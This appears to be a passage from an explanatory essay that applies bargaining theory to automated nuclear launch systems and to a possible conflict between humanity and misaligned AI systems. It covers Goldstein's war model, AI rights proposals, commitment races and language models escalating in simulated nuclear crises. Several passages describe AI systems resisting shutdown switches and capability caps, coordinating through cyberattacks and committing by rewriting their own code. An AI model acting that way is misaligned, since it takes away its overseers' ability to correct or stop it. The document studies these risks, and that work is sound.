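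Horowitz agrees that leaders usually want to keep their freedom to decide, and that armed forces want full control of their most destructive weapons. He thinks that how far a state automates depends mostly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a first strike. A risky automated system offers little to a state with submarines that an enemy cannot find, but more to one that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first few minutes of an attack. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted, and thinks that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits the same pattern, because Russia considers its conventional forces inferior to those of the United States. Autocrats might also trust a computer to carry out a launch order more than they trust their own officers.

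On this account, states would automate to survive an attack, and winning concessions would be a secondary use. But a state with an automated retaliation system could later connect it to a different trigger, such as an attack on troops occupying a neighbour's land. Horowitz's argument also implies that threatening a weak nuclear power's ability to retaliate may push it towards automation. More secure weapons would reduce this pressure but would not remove the temptation to use automation for coercion.

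Existing limits are mostly statements of policy. The United States, Britain, France and China have said they will keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer says they agreed easily because neither would ever have considered anything else. If so, the agreement may do little to restrain a later leader who wants something different.

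American law is also weaker than people sometimes suggest. According to the Congressional Record (2024), Senator Markey and three colleagues proposed a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The provision that Congress passed, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, says that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It therefore says less about computers that supply the warnings and options a president relies on. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* shows that the provision is titled a "Sense of Congress", which usually expresses an opinion and imposes no enforceable duty.

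In September 2026, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that governments had no agreed definition of keeping a human in the loop, and no rules or means of holding each other to it. He calls for a formal commitment by the major nuclear powers, ideally in a binding agreement. Schwartz and Horowitz also favour a treaty, although they think compliance may be impossible to check. They suggest governments could threaten sanctions against any state they find building an automated launch system.

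A treaty that nobody can verify might still work against threats made to win concessions. A state could hide a system it had built to retaliate if its leaders were killed, but to win a concession it would have to tell its opponent about the system, and so admit to breaking the treaty. A bluffing state would also have to claim it had broken the treaty, so the treaty would discourage bluffs too.

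## Whether the argument carries over to AI systems as parties

An AI system with goals of its own could be a party to a dispute, unlike an automated launch system, which only carries out a decision that a government has already made. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to this case and concludes that the standard obstacles to agreement would be unusually large.

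### Humanity and AI systems as the two sides

Goldstein assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He expects conflicting goals because developers shape a system's goals indirectly, through training, which can produce goals they did not intend. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and freedom of action, which puts AI systems in competition with people. Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it, and Goldstein thinks existing systems already have many of the necessary skills.

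The assumption about power limits the argument to AI systems in a wide middle range of power relative to humanity. A much weaker system would pose little danger, and a much stronger one would have practically no reason to bargain.

In Goldstein's version of the model, a war destroys a fraction of the disputed good and the winner takes the rest. The good might be computing power or control over parts of the internet rather than land.

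The AI side would need some way to act together, though not necessarily a government. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could vote online, pool money in digital currencies and use cyberattacks to punish members that refused to cooperate. They could also fight without much coordination, as guerrillas do in a civil war.

### Why agreement could be harder to reach

If two sides disagree about who would win a war, there may be no division that satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Benchmark scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war. People have never fought a war against AI systems, and some weapons, such as biological ones, may not work against software. Developers also cannot tell from a trained system's inner workings how it would pursue its goals. Uncertainty alone need not make the two sides disagree about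 the odds, but Goldstein expects AI systems and people to analyse the evidence differently. People who see AI systems only as tools may be certain that humanity would win. The uncertainty is mostly about strength, and Fey and Ramsay found that uncertainty about strength is harder to overcome in peace talks than uncertainty about costs.

AI systems may also become stronger quickly. Suppose the two sides divide a good worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. The winner of a war fought now gets both goods, and war costs each side 0.1. The AI side would win 20 per cent of the time now and 80 per cent later. Humanity can expect 1.5 from fighting now. If it waits, the AI side will later leave it at most 0.3, so peace is worth no more than 1.3 to humanity even if it keeps the whole of the first good. Humanity therefore attacks, although the AI side would give up its entire share of the first good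 to prevent this. If the AI side's chance of winning rose only to 30 per cent, humanity could count on at least 0.6 later, and peace could bring it 1.6, which is more than it expects from fighting now.

Goldstein expects large shifts for three reasons. Capabilities have risen predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. He worries most about sudden jumps because later work by Fearon suggests that rational parties can often handle a gradual change by bargaining.

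Some disputes would be over things that change each side's power in later disputes. People would gain power by obtaining a switch that can turn an AI system off, and the system would gain power by obtaining the right to improve itself. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities, but a system whose goals conflict with people's would have the same reason to resist a cap as to resist the switch.

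Goldstein's other concern is how destructive a war would become. Schelling argued that enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement, by stopping at some obvious line such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these figures, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Such lines work best when they protect something on both sides, and AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect. Data centres may also be in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders.

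The lack of such limits does not by itself make war more likely, because a side that expects a total war has more reason to settle. Uncertainty and shifts in power are stronger reasons to expect war, but Goldstein does not estimate how likely they make war. Power has shifted between states without a war, as when the United States overtook Britain.

### When one side is much stronger

The largest share humanity can keep in a settlement equals its chance of winning plus the AI side's cost of war. If humanity tried to keep more, the AI side would rather fight.

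| AI side's chance of winning | AI side's cost of war | Least share the AI side accepts | Most that humanity can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 per cent | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 99 per cent | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 per cent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Goldstein restricts his argument to the middle range because he expects the cost of conflict to fall as one side becomes much stronger. The bargaining range then shrinks towards a single division in which the stronger side has everything. In the last row, humanity has no chance of winning but can still keep a tenth of the good, because the AI side would lose as much by fighting for that tenth as it would gain.

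An AI system might have a low cost of war without being much stronger, for example because it has backup copies that would survive an attack on its hardware. If the AI system took A's place in the running example and its cost fell from 0.1 to zero, the least it would accept would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and the most that a binding commitment could add would halve. Commitment would be worth more to an AI system that depended on power stations and chip factories run by people, because its threats would otherwise be hard to believe.

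Low costs of fighting are more dangerous when people cannot observe them. Suppose humanity makes one final offer and knows only that the AI side's cost lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Humanity does best by offering 0.55. An AI side with a cost below 0.05 refuses and fights, so the chance of war is 25 per cent. If humanity knew that the cost was below 0.1, it would offer 0.6 and there would be no war. An AI side with low costs therefore gets better terms and fights less if people can see that its costs are low.

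### Giving AI systems something to lose

If the stronger side's cost of war protects the weaker side, people could try to raise that cost. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose doing this through law. An AI system is currently a company's property, and the company will want to replace a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. A system that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. In their model, each side does best by trying to disable the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Threatening to punish the system does little to deter it, because it already expects people to turn it off.

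Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would solve the problem. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and it would help one side only at the other's expense. They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. No court could enforce a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, since a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each side would then lose future trade by fighting.

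Suppose peace is worth 0.5 to each side, a surprise attack gives the attacker 0.7 and the victim 0.1, and each side gets 0.3 if both attack. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 0.3 to each side's value of peace, neither wants to attack a peaceful partner. But each still wants to attack if it expects to be attacked, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. A side should stay peaceful only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If trade adds 0.5 instead, that threshold falls to two-fifths.

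Some commentators object that human labour will eventually be worth nothing to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. Even if AI systems do every job better than people, they may gain by buying some work from people and spending their own time on something more valuable. This shows that trade may remain worth something, but not that it will be worth more than what an AI system could take by force. If the AI side is certain to win and would lose only trade worth 0.02 by fighting, humanity can keep at most 0.02.

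Property could also make AI systems more powerful, one of the causes of war that Goldstein fears. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen and also consider imposing legal duties on AI systems.

Trade raises humanity's cost of war as well as the AI side's. It makes the AI side's ordinary threats less believable, but it makes a binding threat to attack more profitable. If humanity's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the running example, an AI side with a binding threat can demand 0.9 instead of 0.7.

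### Whether there is anyone to bargain with

The argument assumes that an AI system would consider an offer. A dangerous system might instead be like a hurricane, whose damage no concession could prevent. Goldstein assumes that AI systems reason strategically, which rules this out, but a system that reasons well can still have goals that make a settlement difficult.

For instance, a system might need all of the world's computing power for a project and have no use for less. If it has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a cost of war of 0.1, it would rather fight than accept nine tenths of the computing power. Fearon's assumption about gambling excludes such cases. Both sides would still prefer a lottery for all of the computing power to a war, but only if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

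It may also be unclear who can make an agreement on behalf of the AI systems. A promise by one system does not bind the others, or even its own copies. Goldstein suggests developing AI systems with many different designs to make it harder for them to organise against people, but this would probably also make it harder for them to reach and keep an agreement that covers them all.

### How software might commit itself

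People find it difficult to make threats they cannot later take back. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how a situation arose. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects to gain from it, and gives in to one whenever resisting would leave it worse off. If two such agents meet, the one that commits first can get most of what it wants.

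Kokotajlo thinks this matters more for AI systems because they could commit themselves by altering their own code. An opponent able to inspect the code would not have to rely on a promise. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses another way AI systems might commit themselves, which is to deploy subagents with binding instructions that others can audit.

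The same ability could help keep the peace. An AI system could bind itself to cooperate with any opponent that had made the same commitment. Binding commitments could also solve the problem of shifting power. In the example with two goods, humanity attacks because the AI side cannot bind itself to be generous later. If it could bind itself to leave humanity more than half of the second good, humanity would do better by keeping the first good and staying at peace.

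But opponents may find these commitments hard to check. If Goldstein is right that people cannot tell what a trained system will do from its inner workings, publishing those workings would do little to prove that it is committed. A short program is easier to inspect, but the opponent must also know that no other copy of the system can switch it off. A system that can rewrite its code to make a commitment may also be able to rewrite it to escape. After a refusal, both sides would want the system to escape its commitment, as they would with a government's automated launch system.

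### Racing to commit

If commitments are reliable, each side has a reason to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo explains that who is "first" depends on which side learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose, not necessarily on which commitment was made earlier. An AI system that studied its opponent carefully might discover a commitment it would then have to accommodate, so it has a reason to commit before it learns much. The two sides would be better off if both waited until they knew more, but each can gain by committing early.

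Even commitments meant to protect against threats can cause a war. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit to punishing bullying but define a fair demand differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can divide the same good differently. Suppose war would leave both sides with nothing, A values its share in proportion to its size, and B values its share at the square root of its size. The Nash solution gives A about 0.667 of the good, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 0.618. If A has bound itself to accept no less than its Nash share, and B has bound itself to concede no more than A's Kalai-Smorodinsky share, they go to war and destroy the whole good, though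 their positions differ by only about a twentieth of it.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, war between two equal sides can be very likely when commitments are easy to make and reliable, and an AI system might be able to make such a commitment through a change to its code. Kokotajlo does not claim that disaster is the normal outcome, and he is unsure how serious the problem is.

One objection is that any AI system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to avoid such a trap. Kokotajlo answers that the system would be under pressure to commit early, before it had thought the matter through. Another objection is that people rarely make brutal threats or fight costly battles with each other. He answers that AI systems could make more drastic commitments than people can, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation.

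The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent AI system could escape the race by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days, the author found a flaw that might be fatal, and now claimed only that the proposal would stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from ending in disaster. Even that would help the two systems in the example, which would avoid war if each had allowed for giving up a further 0.025 of the good when their demands conflicted.

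Two AI systems could also bind themselves to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the running example with costs of 0.1 each, a simulation that A wins 60 per cent of the time is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is 0.1 more for each than a real war. Simulating the war would also get around disagreement about who would win, provided both sides trusted the simulation.

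For the simulation to be accurate, though, the sides would have to reveal their weapons and plans, which Japan could not do in 1904 without spoiling its attack. Sides too suspicious to exchange such information to bargain may also be too suspicious to exchange it for a simulation. A system that could commit first would also have less interest in a simulation, because it could get 0.7 with a binding demand.

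### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can yet observe an AI system bargaining over territory of its own, but researchers have asked language models to play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

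| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that roughly matched the announcement | 72 per cent | 75 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Times it chose one of the eight concessions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out. Claude made 34. It usually did what it had announced at low levels of conflict, but often went further at nuclear levels.

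In the games without a deadline, escalation won territory because the rules gave land to whichever side had chosen the more extreme action, in proportion to the difference. Claude escalated steadily and won every game against another model. GPT-5.2 showed restraint, which its opponents detected, and it lost every time. No side made concessions, so the games do not show that a reputation for escalation persuades an opponent to settle.

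The rules may also explain why no model conceded, since they gave players little reason to do so, whatever their disposition. A player that chose a milder action than its opponent lost territory, and the final score counted only territory. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces but did not otherwise reduce the score. Players could not propose a division and bind themselves to it. Some scenarios also stated that players would lose their allies if they backed down. Payne instead suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that concern for their reputations deterred them.

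The comparison between models is more informative, since they all played by the same rules. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear levels by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. The models also made threats in different ways. Gemini sometimes described its unpredictability as a deliberate tactic, but its opponents trusted it less and it won the fewest games.

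But these tendencies were not stable. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Anyone who tested it only without a deadline would have underestimated how far it could escalate. Because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, the deadline may not explain the whole change. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

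Payne summarises earlier studies that also found that models behave differently from one another and that wording strongly affects their behaviour. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, while Gemini exploited cooperative ones. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were more aggressive than human experts, and their behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

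It is also unclear whether the games measure the models' own dispositions or those of the characters they played. Payne's instructions described one leader as cautious and worried about his image, and the other as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model might escalate because it was playing its character well. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the models differ, but not that any of them would act the same way when pursuing its own goals, as the AI systems in Goldstein's argument do.

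The results are more directly relevant to a government that uses a language model as an adviser or negotiator. If opponents can recognise a restrained model and take advantage of it, the government has the same reason to choose a tougher one that citizens have to choose a hawkish leader. To test whether a tougher model would win better terms, researchers would need to let the models make binding offers and vary what each side loses by fighting, as Abbink and colleagues did with students.
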